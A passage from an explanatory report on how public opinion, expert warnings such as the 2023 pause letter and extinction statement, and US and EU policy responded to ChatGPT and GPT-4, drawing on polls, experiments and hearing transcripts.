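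Opinion did dip briefly, however. Respondents who had heard of ChatGPT rated its likely effect on society from 1 (worse) to 7 (better). The average was 3.58 in January and February, 3.32 in March and April, 3.54 in the summer and 3.59 in the autumn. The drop is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be noise. New arrivals in the group probably don't explain it either, because the roughly 180 people who had learned of ChatGPT since the previous round would have needed an average of about 2.4 to pull the figure down by themselves. The timing of the drop fits GPT-4 and the pause letter, which came eight days apart. The recovery by summer suggests that the reaction wore off within months, at least in the Netherlands.

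Dutch readers may still have got some of their worry from the news. The surveys began after ChatGPT's launch and could have missed an earlier change. The calculation can also detect only differences between readers of different outlets. If every newspaper and television channel ran the same frightening story in the same week, it would have affected everybody, and the researchers would have found no link to reading habits. The English-language results compare coverage before and after the launch, while the Dutch results cover only the period after it, so coverage could easily have become more alarming around the launch and then stopped getting worse.

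### Did people who heard more worry more?

Concern rose by 16 points among the Americans who told Pew Research Center that they had heard a lot about AI. But that group also grew during 2023, and some of the newcomers may have started following AI news because they were already worried. The rise therefore doesn't show that hearing about AI made people worry.

A rough calculation suggests that newcomers to the group explain only part of its rise in concern. Suppose that nobody left the group. In the summer, 33% of adults had heard a lot about AI and 47% of those were mostly concerned, which is 15.5% of all adults (33 × 0.47). The original members were 26% of adults, and 31% of them had been concerned. If they had not changed their minds, they would have supplied 8.1% (26 × 0.31), leaving 7.4% to come from the newcomers, who were only 7% of adults. At least some original members must therefore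 have become more worried. If 58% of the newcomers were concerned, the same share as among people who had heard only a little about AI, concern among the original members rose to about 44%, an increase of 13 points instead of 16.

Concern rose slightly more among people who had heard only a little about AI, which is a more serious problem for the news explanation. A few headlines may have been enough to worry people, but there is no sign that hearing more made them more worried.

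### What warnings do to people who read them

The best experiments on warnings are in Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments between February and June 2024, they recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain and showed some of them five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others saw headlines about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The effect was weaker on a ten-point scale, and no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple hypothesis tests.

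So warnings modestly strengthen the belief they are aimed at. Their effect on everyday worries was less reliable. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, but in the third the increase was 0.12 and could have been due to chance. All the groups remained more worried about problems such as misinformation and lost jobs than about extinction. Pew's question was about AI "in daily life", so a person could come to believe in a small risk of extinction without changing her answer.

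These experiments may understate what warnings did in 2023. By 2024 many people in the control group had presumably heard that AI might kill everyone, so they learned little from another five headlines. The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the news* tested real articles and videos in April 2023, when the idea was newer to most people. It showed each of seven items, from outlets including CNN, *Time* and Fox News, to 50 Americans. Average concern rose by between 0.7 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Those are large effects, but the organisation exists to raise awareness of this risk, and the study had no control group. It also asked people the same question immediately before and after a frightening article or video, so they could fairly easily guess what answer the researchers hoped for.

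The same organisation also asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, without mentioning AI. Otto reports in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that AI was named by 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in a later survey. He calls the method rough, and each sample had about 300 people. Even so, the great majority of Americans did not spontaneously connect AI with extinction in the weeks after the pause letter. Extinction also seems to be a weak theme for campaigners. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that, in a test of messages on 1,063 people, extinction performed worst in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people.

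### Nobody was measuring often enough

A weekly survey running through 2023 could have shown whether American opinion turned after ChatGPT, after GPT-4 or after the extinction statement. In 2020, Jason Jones, one of the Stony Brook researchers who surveyed Americans about general intelligence, began a weekly survey asking Americans how much they opposed or supported the development of AI (Jones 2026, *Support for AI Development*). He stopped in April 2022, after 82 weeks and seven months before ChatGPT, and started again on 18 April 2024 with a daily survey of 11 people. Every release and warning in question fell within that two-year gap.

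The surveys on either side of the gap are hard to compare because Jones changed the question. In April 2022 people were asked how much they opposed or supported AI development, and average support was about half a point above neutral (4.48 on a scale from 1 to 7). The daily survey instead asked how much they agreed with a statement of support, and in its first month the average was about one point above neutral on a scale of the same length. Support may have risen while concern about AI was also rising, but people tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them, so the new wording may explain the increase. In the daily survey, support rose until around April 2025, give or take several weeks, and then began to fall, two years after GPT-4 and the pause letter.

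Even weekly data might not have separated those two events, which came only eight days apart. Pew found almost no change two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and the Dutch dip came in March or April, so the spring of 2023 is a more likely turning point than the launch. These dates do not show whether people were reacting to GPT-4, to the warnings or to the growing volume of news about both.

### How much each route can explain

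Personal use explains little or none of the 14-point American rise. In March 2023, 14% of adults had used ChatGPT. If 38% of those users were already mostly concerned, like the rest of the country, the national figure would have risen by less than 9 points even if all the other users had become concerned. If the share of adults who had used ChatGPT had grown by half by the summer, the maximum would have been 13 points. The British experiment suggests that use actually reduced concern. A 10-point fall in worry among 14% of adults would lower the national figure by 1.4 points, so concern might have risen very slightly more if nobody had been able to try ChatGPT.

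Extinction warnings probably explain some of the rise, but less than half. The share of Americans who spontaneously named AI as an extinction threat grew 5 points by April 2023 and 8 points by April 2024. Some of those people were already mostly concerned, so they would not have changed their answer to Pew's question. But a warning from a famous scientist could have made people generally uneasy about AI even if they never thought of extinction, and no experiment from 2023 measured that effect properly.

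Ordinary news coverage, along with conversation and social media, is therefore the most likely source of most of the rise, though the evidence is largely circumstantial. Coverage grew about sixfold, mentioned danger more often, and could reach the 44% of American adults who by March 2023 had heard of ChatGPT but not used it. The Dutch study found no effect from the tone of what people read, so the amount of coverage may have mattered more, by making AI seem less distant and more likely to affect people's own lives. OpenAI's releases prompted much of that coverage, so visible progress still contributed to the concern, but mostly among people who were reading about it. If millions of people had tried a chatbot without journalists covering it, the public might have become slightly less worried.

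## The pause letter and the extinction statement

Worry in opinion polls puts little pressure on anyone until somebody turns it into a demand. Campaigners and AI researchers tried to do this twice in the spring of 2023. In the pause letter, they asked AI companies to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months, and in the extinction statement, they asked the world to take AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Neither text came from a mass movement. Some of the experts behind them had worried for years, while others were reacting to ChatGPT and GPT-4 at the same time as the public.

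### A halt above GPT-4

In its letter, the Future of Life Institute asked "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include every key developer. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the companies and outside experts would write shared safety rules for advanced AI, and independent auditors would check that developers followed them. The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and legal liability for harm caused by AI. Companies could continue selling existing models and doing other AI research.

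The letter did not define "more powerful". According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the amount of computation used to train a model is a good proxy for its power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. The institute did not propose a number. But naming GPT-4 made the demand easy to understand, and the pause would have restricted almost no one in the field, since only a few companies could train anything larger.

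In the letter, the institute also cited two March 2023 papers about GPT-4 as evidence that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks. It quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and replied, "That point is now."

If OpenAI had held its models back for a year, the institute might still have written a letter, though it would have had to be a different one. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that the institute had collected hundreds of signatures from researchers and industry figures weeks before publication. The press was covering the letter by 29 March, fifteen days after GPT-4's release, so the planning may have begun before the release.

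The institute's staff drafted the text in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. Other signatories learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names on 29 March, including Elon Musk and Apple's cofounder Steve Wozniak. The institute counted 27,565 by 5 May and more than 30,000 by September. Struckman and Kupiec give over 50,000, which does not fit these counts. Early on, someone leaked the letter on social media, and pranksters added a few people who had not signed it. The institute says that it then improved its checks and that the prominent names are genuine.

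### What changed Bengio's and Hinton's minds

The Future of Life Institute had worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014, and Russell had published a book on controlling AI in 2019. Their worry therefore did not begin with ChatGPT, though the same argument does not apply to Bengio.

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio writes that he read Russell's book before publication and understood its argument, but still thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away and carried on with his research. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language had impressed him. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, which he had been trying to add to AI himself. He revised his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.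 In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he adds that he probably would not have signed a letter like the pause letter a year earlier.

Bengio had known the argument for about four years and changed course only when he saw what the models could do. This is unusually good evidence that a demonstration can persuade someone when an argument has not, though it is still one man's recollection. TIME describes his reaction to ChatGPT as "visceral", which is hard to reconcile with his own account that he began by looking for mistakes.

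Bengio also signed because he thought ChatGPT had increased commercial competition tenfold and given less cautious companies an advantage. So he was alarmed by the race the release had set off as well as by the models' abilities. If a release makes companies hurry and then leads scientists to ask them to slow down, its net effect on caution could easily be negative.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio for work on neural networks, left Google at the start of May 2023 and began warning that AI could wipe out humanity. *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) quotes him as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people. One of his reasons was that GPT-4 knew far more than any one person, despite having far fewer connections than a human brain.

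But Hinton had reasons to worry apart from OpenAI's products. When Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, asked what had changed his mind, he named PaLM, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny. "That shocked me," he said. He praised Google for having had chatbots for quite a long time without releasing them. He also made an argument about digital systems in general, that thousands of copies can share whatever one of them learns, while people have to teach each other slowly.

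Public access probably mattered more to Bengio, who worked at a university, than to Hinton, who could see Google's unreleased models. Without ChatGPT, Hinton might well have issued a similar warning in 2023, though fewer journalists would have been looking for a story about AI. He called his reasons for leaving Google complicated, and they also included his age (75) and wanting to speak without censoring himself.

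Among experts, the new models mainly changed who was willing to speak. Long-standing campaigners wrote the texts, and eminent newcomers made them harder to dismiss. Growing public concern cannot have been the main cause, because the institute dated its letter only eight days after GPT-4's release, and a Pew survey in mid-December had found almost no change in opinion. Expert demands and public worry grew at the same time, and news coverage of each probably increased the other.

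### Signing without expecting a pause

Many signatories did not want the pause the letter requested, or did not expect it to happen. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied the signatories for a course in the spring of 2023. They emailed the first hundred with public addresses, along with nearly every early signatory from MIT. Of the 143 people they contacted, 37 gave interviews or answered a questionnaire, and 21 of those 37 spoke to them in person.

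Almost none of the 37 signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. In a shorter account for Communications of the ACM, Struckman and Kupiec wrote that many of the 37 "neither anticipated nor advocated for a pause".

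These people all signed the pause letter because they thought companies were developing and releasing AI too fast. Peter Reiner, a professor of neuroethics, hoped it would give "some cover to companies for being cautious". The roboticist Alan Winfield wanted regulators to act and said that without them, a thousand signatures would make no difference. Others wanted the public to pay attention, and Joe Kwon, an AI researcher, said he would be happy with that even if the pause never happened. Their worries included misinformation, fraud, people's emotional attachment to chatbots, job losses, and the power of a few large companies. Some feared extinction, but many were more concerned about existing problems.

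Only about a quarter of the people contacted took part. They came from the earliest signatories, many of whom the institute had approached personally, so the results may not hold for the thousands who signed later. But signatories had some reason to defend the letter, which makes their doubts more believable than the same doubts from critics.

The famous signatories were not much more hopeful. *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Musk told a conference in June that he had wanted to state his view for the record. Bengio said there was only a slim hope of persuading the companies. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, has said the aim was to make the worry respectable. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of both Skype and the institute,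 similarly said that he wanted to make experts' growing fears known and see how people responded. In March, however, the institute had described its "central hope" as a real pause in which the companies would coordinate on safety, so these more modest accounts of its aim may partly reflect the pause's failure.

Critics of the proposal often agreed that AI was dangerous. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the pause a collective action problem. Each company might prefer that everyone stop, but one that stopped alone would lose ground to the others. Hinton refused to support a pause because he expected the research to continue in China. The institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that a commitment by all the companies would relieve the pressure on each of them. The government moratorium was meant to solve the same problem by forcing companies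 to stop. But the institute could not penalise a company that refused or a government that did nothing, so its letter was public pressure only to the extent that other people were ready to penalise them. No company paused, and Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, conceded on behalf of the institute that they had sped up "if anything".

### A sentence that company heads could sign

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement had over 300 signatories at its release (Fortune, 2023). They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Microsoft's chief technology officer also signed, but Meta's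 leaders did not.

The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. The statement was meant to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared those concerns, so that everyone would know it and know that the others knew it too. A researcher who privately fears extinction may keep quiet if she thinks her colleagues will laugh at her, and a public list of eminent signatories makes it safer to speak. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, gave a simpler reason in ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, saying that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

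None of the three company heads had signed the pause letter, and the difference between the two texts is probably enough to explain why. The extinction statement does not say who should reduce the risk, how, or by when, so a chief executive could sign it and still train larger models without breaking any promise. Following the pause letter would have stopped his company's main work while competitors might have carried on.

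People could also have non-commercial reasons for signing the extinction statement but not the pause letter. Hinton did this after leaving Google, because he thought a pause unworkable. Emad Mostaque, the head of the image-generation company Stability AI, signed both. But the company heads' signatures did not meet the definition of caution as conduct that requires a sacrifice. They were useful to campaigners, who could now quote the builders of the technology on its dangers.

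### What Americans told pollsters

Pollsters soon tested how many people agreed with the experts. On 3 April YouGov (2023) told 20,810 US adults that more than 1,000 "technology leaders" had signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing certain large-scale AI systems, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they were for or against "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Forty-one per cent supported it strongly and 28% somewhat, while 13% were opposed and 18% unsure.

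YouGov's sample was huge, but its question mentioned the letter's supporters and none of its opponents. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, tried to correct this in a poll of 2,444 US adults on 14 April by showing them messages on both sides before they answered (Elsey and Moss, 2023, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*). AI Impacts, which compiled the pause polls, gives the result as 51% in support and 25% opposed. Support was 18 points lower than in the YouGov poll, and opposition was nearly twice as high. Some of the gap may come from other differences, since Rethink Priorities asked about AI "research" and YouGov about "development". Even so, supporters outnumbered opponents by two to one after reading the case against a pause.

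The same list shows how much the answer options matter. In one YouGov poll, 80% of people supported a six-month pause and 19% opposed it, while in another the figures were 56% and 20%. The first poll's answers add up to 99%, so it apparently left out people who were unsure. In the second, about a quarter of respondents had no opinion. AI Impacts also warns that several of the organisations asking these questions may have their own agendas.

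The extinction questions have similar problems. In April, YouGov found that 46% of people were very or somewhat concerned that AI might cause the end of the human race. Yet only 12% of Americans in an Existential Risk Observatory survey that month named AI when asked to list possible causes of extinction. Evidently, many people worried about it when a pollster raised it but would not have thought of it themselves. In YouGov's follow-up poll, 62% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 29% of those aged 65 and over. Pew's question about AI in daily life showed the opposite pattern, with older people more worried.

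In May, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, 22% disagreed, and 17% were unsure. The Center for AI Safety used the 61% figure in its press release as evidence that Americans believed AI "threatens humanity's future". That is a stronger claim, since someone worried about fake news or mass unemployment could reasonably say AI poses risks to humanity without expecting it to end human life.

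On 2 and 3 June, Rethink Priorities asked 2,503 Americans about the extinction statement itself. According to the headline of its *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023), they believed that mitigating AI risk was a global priority. But Elsey and Moss cautioned that the subject was "still only just surfacing" in public discussion, and that events and media coverage could still greatly influence opinion.

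These polls show that many people sympathized with the campaigners, but passively. If YouGov's 69% is right, about 180 million American adults supported a pause, while the letter had about 30,000 signatures worldwide by September. Most of those adults had probably never heard of the letter before a pollster described it. Politicians could see that a pause was popular, but not whether it would affect how anyone voted.

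### Criticisms and replies

Critics often complained that the letters exaggerated what AI could do, and so advertised it. The Future of Life Institute replied that current systems were already competitive with people at many tasks, and that several companies were openly trying to build AI as capable as the best humans at almost everything. It accepted that it might be wrong about how soon they would succeed. Bengio answered that a decision-maker has to prepare for a danger that a scientist would hesitate to assert. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi thought the conservative response to a 10% chance of a nuclear chain reaction was to play it down, while his colleague Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions.

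The complaint has more force if alarming language attracts investors. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* claims that talk of existential risk intensifies investment in the digital economy. The letters may have added to the investment boom, but it began before them. Microsoft announced its multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI two months before the pause letter, and the wider rush into language models was under way by March.

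Other critics argued that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) made the same argument, saying that governments should deal first with job losses, bias and concentrated computing power. The Future of Life Institute replied that the two concerns were compatible and that it had supported rules on present harms, including the EU's AI Act. The pause letter itself mentions propaganda and lost jobs, which many of its signatories cared about most.

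Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi designed their three experiments to test this objection. If extinction headlines crowd out other worries, people who read them should rate AI's immediate harms as less serious than people who read no headlines do. In the second experiment, readers of extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third experiment, with 4,800 people, they rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Ratings of how likely the immediate harms were did not fall in either experiment.

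A few headlines about extinction do not seem to make individuals care less about bias or misinformation. But people can rate one risk higher without rating another lower, whereas a Senate committee has limited time for hearings and a research funder has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and treats the effect on funding and regulators' attention as an open question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) judges the distraction claim largely unsupported, because attention to immediate problems has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. That is evidence against a severe distraction effect, but attention to immediate problems might have grown faster without the letters.

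Critics also suspected the signatories of trying to help their own companies. A pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 would have held OpenAI back while smaller developers caught up, and the letter's signatories included Mostaque and Musk, who announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Critics of the extinction statement suspected the market leaders, who might gain from making their products sound powerful or from rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, a smaller AI company, called debating extinction "an absurd use of our time", though he also had a commercial interest in the matter.

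These motives cannot explain every signatory. Most of the prominent names on the pause letter were academics, and Hinton had left a senior job at Google before he signed the extinction statement. Bengio suspected that many people inside the companies wanted regulation because it would stop less cautious competitors from gaining an advantage. If he was right, those companies should have welcomed binding rules when legislators began writing them.

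## Hearings, orders and laws in the United States and the European Union

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before he signed the extinction statement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to license his own industry. Over the following year, senators held more hearings and a series of private forums, and the White House collected safety promises from AI companies and then issued an executive order. The European Union also finished a law it had been drafting since 2021. Only the European law gave a regulator lasting power to fine the developers of frontier models.

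### A hearing that opened with a cloned voice

Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, opened the hearing with a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT and spoken in a clone of his voice, which software had produced after training on his Senate speeches. He called the result impressive, then asked what would have happened if the recording had endorsed Ukraine's surrender. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, said that "a year ago we couldn't have had this hearing" because the technology had not yet entered public consciousness, according to the transcript in Hendrix (2023).

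Hawley's statement is some evidence of why the subcommittee met, because he helped to run it, although politicians like to look responsive. His colleague Marsha Blackburn had asked ChatGPT for a song in the style of the country singer Garth Brooks. Amy Klobuchar's office had asked it for a tweet about queues at a Minnesota polling place, and the tweet directed voters to an invented address. Using ChatGPT had calmed people in the British experiment. It did not reassure the senators, perhaps because they had tested it on things they already worried about, such as elections and musicians' rights.

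Blumenthal, Dick Durbin and Chris Coons also gave an older reason to act, saying that Congress had failed to regulate social media in time and should not repeat the mistake. Alex Padilla pointed out that AI was not new, and that another Senate committee was holding a hearing on the government's use of AI that same morning.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each of the three witnesses to name two or three rules they would impose. Altman wanted a new agency to license work on AI above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. He also wanted audits by independent experts and safety tests that a model must pass before release, for instance on whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet. When Jon Ossoff asked where to set the threshold for licensing, Altman said the amount of computation used in training would be the easiest measure, but he preferred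 a threshold based on abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He told Mazie Hirono that the licences were for future systems and that current models did not need them.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, wanted AI products to go through a safety review, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines, before companies offered them to 100 million people. He also asked for an agency that could recall products after release and for public funding of research on trustworthy AI. Visible AI prompted his call for caution. He had moved into policy in February 2023, after Microsoft left its Bing chatbot on the market even though it had behaved alarmingly towards a journalist.

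Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, disagreed with both men. She proposed what she called precision regulation, in which Congress would regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest, but not the underlying technology. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with a machine and assess the effects of high-risk systems. She first said no new agency was needed, but softened that position when Cory Booker pressed her.

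Hawley also asked whether the pause letter was right. Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but he rejected a pause of fixed length. Marcus, who had signed the letter, said he supported it "spiritually, not literally". Blumenthal warned that foreign rivals would carry on, and Booker said, "Nobody's pausing." Senators were discussing the campaigners' central demand within two months of the letter, but none at the hearing endorsed it.

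The witnesses' own proposals did somewhat better. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Durbin, Booker, Lindsey Graham and Peter Welch supported a federal AI agency. In September Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for a law requiring developers of models like GPT-4 to get a licence from an independent body. Congress did not pass it, and in July 2024 senators on another committee were still discussing whether to create an agency and require licences, according to a transcript by Miller. Blumenthal had warned in May that the companies would "run circles around" even ten new agencies if those agencies lacked money and scientists.

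The United States adopted neither the review before release nor the recall power that Marcus had proposed. The nearest equivalent was a small AI Safety Institute that the Commerce Department set up in November 2023 to develop tests, but it could not block a product. Congress did not enact Montgomery's plan either, but regulators continued to apply existing law to particular uses of AI, which was close to what she wanted. Colorado enacted a version of her plan in 2024.

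### Local officials wanted regulation but were unsure what kind

The senators mostly agreed that government should act, but not on what it should do. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among local officials in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. They put the same questions to 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in the spring of 2022 and to a separate sample of 504 in May and June 2023.

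| | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed that government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats who agreed | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans who agreed | 43% | 68% |
| Expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |
| Expected it to be positive | 37% | 22% |

The 18-point change is very unlikely to be due to chance, because its standard error with samples of this size is about 3 points. A change in the parties' shares of the sample does not explain it either, because the 2023 sample contained slightly more Republicans, who were less keen on regulation. Republican support rose by 25 points and Democratic support by 9, but the difference between those increases was not statistically significant.

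Support for particular policies, such as bias audits or stricter privacy rules, did not change significantly, and neither did expectations about AI's effects between 2025 and 2050. Officials may have wanted action without having formed new views about what it should be, but the survey was poor at detecting changes on specific policies. To keep the survey short, the researchers showed each person only five of fifteen proposals. That left roughly 170 answers per proposal in each round, so few that even a ten-point change could be noise.

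More than half of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. The survey's second round coincided with Altman's testimony and the extinction statement, so researchers cannot use its results to separate the effect of the chatbots from that of the warnings. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that other influences may have contributed.

According to counts that Hatz and colleagues cite, members of Congress proposed 181 AI-related bills in 2023, up from 88 the year before, and state legislators proposed 191, an increase of 440%. Only 14 of the state bills became law, many of them on narrow subjects such as faked political advertisements. Introducing a bill takes a legislator very little effort, so these counts are better evidence of attention to AI than of caution about it.

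### Senator Schumer's closed forums

The Senate Judiciary Committee had held five hearings on AI in 2023 by 25 July, according to *The Future is Here* (2023) by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, thought ordinary hearings would be too slow. He and three colleagues hosted nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023, on subjects including jobs, elections, copyright and national security. More than 60 senators attended the first and heard from Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as union leaders and civil rights advocates.

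Schumer kept the press and public out, and senators could not question the guests as they would at a hearing. Hawley refused to attend and objected to asking the largest companies for advice in private. Schumer's office did publish written statements from participants.

The forums imposed no obligations. In May 2024 Schumer's group published a "roadmap" that recommended at least $32 billion a year of federal spending on AI research outside defence and left Senate committees to draft safety laws. Schumer had started the process because AI was moving so fast, but it produced a firmer proposal for speeding AI up than for restraining it.

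### What seven companies promised the White House

The White House moved faster because it did not need a vote. In May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, and on 21 July the administration announced commitments from those four companies, Amazon, Meta and Inflection. The companies promised to:

- have insiders and outsiders attack new models to find dangers before release, a practice called red-teaming
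- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, from theft
- make it easy for outsiders to report flaws
- develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images
- publish what their models can and cannot do
- study harms such as bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with problems such as disease and climate change

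The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than anything then on the market, which excluded GPT-4. Several promises described what the leading companies were already doing. OpenAI, for example, had used outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release. Other companies may have had to change more, and critics could use the public list to hold companies to their promises.

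The administration could not punish a company for breaking its commitments, though the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving consumers, could in principle treat a broken public promise as deception. That would be difficult for a commitment as loosely worded as one to prioritise research. Four days later, Blumenthal praised the administration for recognising the need to act, but he and Hawley continued drafting a law.

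### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 was much longer and mostly instructed the government itself. It directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines for red-teaming, the Commerce Department to recommend ways of labelling AI-generated content, and other departments to address AI in hiring, housing, health care and immigration. Federal agencies had to appoint chief AI officers and follow new rules on their own use of AI.

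The order's binding requirements for frontier developers were based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. A company training a large enough model had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the model weights, and the results of its safety tests. The order set the initial threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data.

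A common approximation shows how high the main threshold was:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and trained on about 300 billion tokens (the word fragments it learns from). Its training therefore took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, about 1/300 of the order's threshold. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold. So the order probably didn't cover any of the models that had alarmed people in 2023, only their successors.

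Owners of computing clusters also had to report any that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days. The government could therefore learn which machines were capable of a reportable training run before anyone began one.

These duties had legal force, since anyone who wilfully withholds information under the Defense Production Act risks a fine of up to $10,000, a trivial sum for a large AI company, or a year in prison. More importantly, the order required very little caution from developers, because it did not require a licence or give the government power to stop a launch. A company could comply fully, report alarming test results and still release the model.

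House Republicans thought President Biden's executive order on AI went too far, and in March 2024 a subcommittee held a hearing called *White House Overreach on AI*. Critics argued that Congress had not meant the Defense Production Act, which the order invoked, as a general power to regulate software. An executive order is easier to undo than a law, and President Trump revoked this one in January 2025.

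### The European law before and after ChatGPT

Successive drafts of the EU's AI Act give the best evidence of what the releases changed. The European Commission, which alone can propose EU laws, published the first draft in April 2021. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then each wrote amendments and negotiated a common text. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) describes this process.

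The Commission's draft regulated AI by its use. It set strict requirements for software that screens job applicants, for example, but not for spam filters. This left a gap for models such as GPT-3, which other companies could build into thousands of products, some risky and some harmless. Uuk (2026) recalls in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the Future of Life Institute and others pointed out the gap in August 2021. The Slovenian government raised it in the Council that November, and the French government pursued it in 2022. Uuk works for the institute and helped to shape the eventual rules, so he has a reason to stress the institute's foresight.

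But the Council's record supports him. It adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch, too soon for the chatbot to have influenced it. According to the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), the text already contained new provisions on general-purpose AI. Some of the requirements for high-risk systems would apply to such AI, but only after the Commission had consulted, studied the likely effects and written a further act specifying how.

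| Draft | Duties on makers of general-purpose AI | Extra duties for some models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commission, April 2021 | No separate regime | None |
| Council, 6 December 2022 | Some high-risk requirements, with details left to a later act | None |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Assess and reduce risks, meet design and environmental requirements, register in an EU database | Generative models: label output, guard against illegal content, summarise copyrighted training data |
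| Final law, 2024 | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, follow copyright law, summarise training data | Models with "systemic risk": evaluations, adversarial testing, incident reports, cybersecurity |

The largest change came between the second and third rows. *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI* (Volpicelli, 2023) reported in March that the chatbot was sending European rulemakers "back to the drawing board". Two German members of the European Parliament had already argued for regulating ChatGPT in speeches it drafted. When the Parliament's political groups reached agreement on 27 April, Agence Europe's *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position on future legislation* said that general-purpose AI was receiving new attention because of the recent arrival of new systems. Some members had wanted a separate law.

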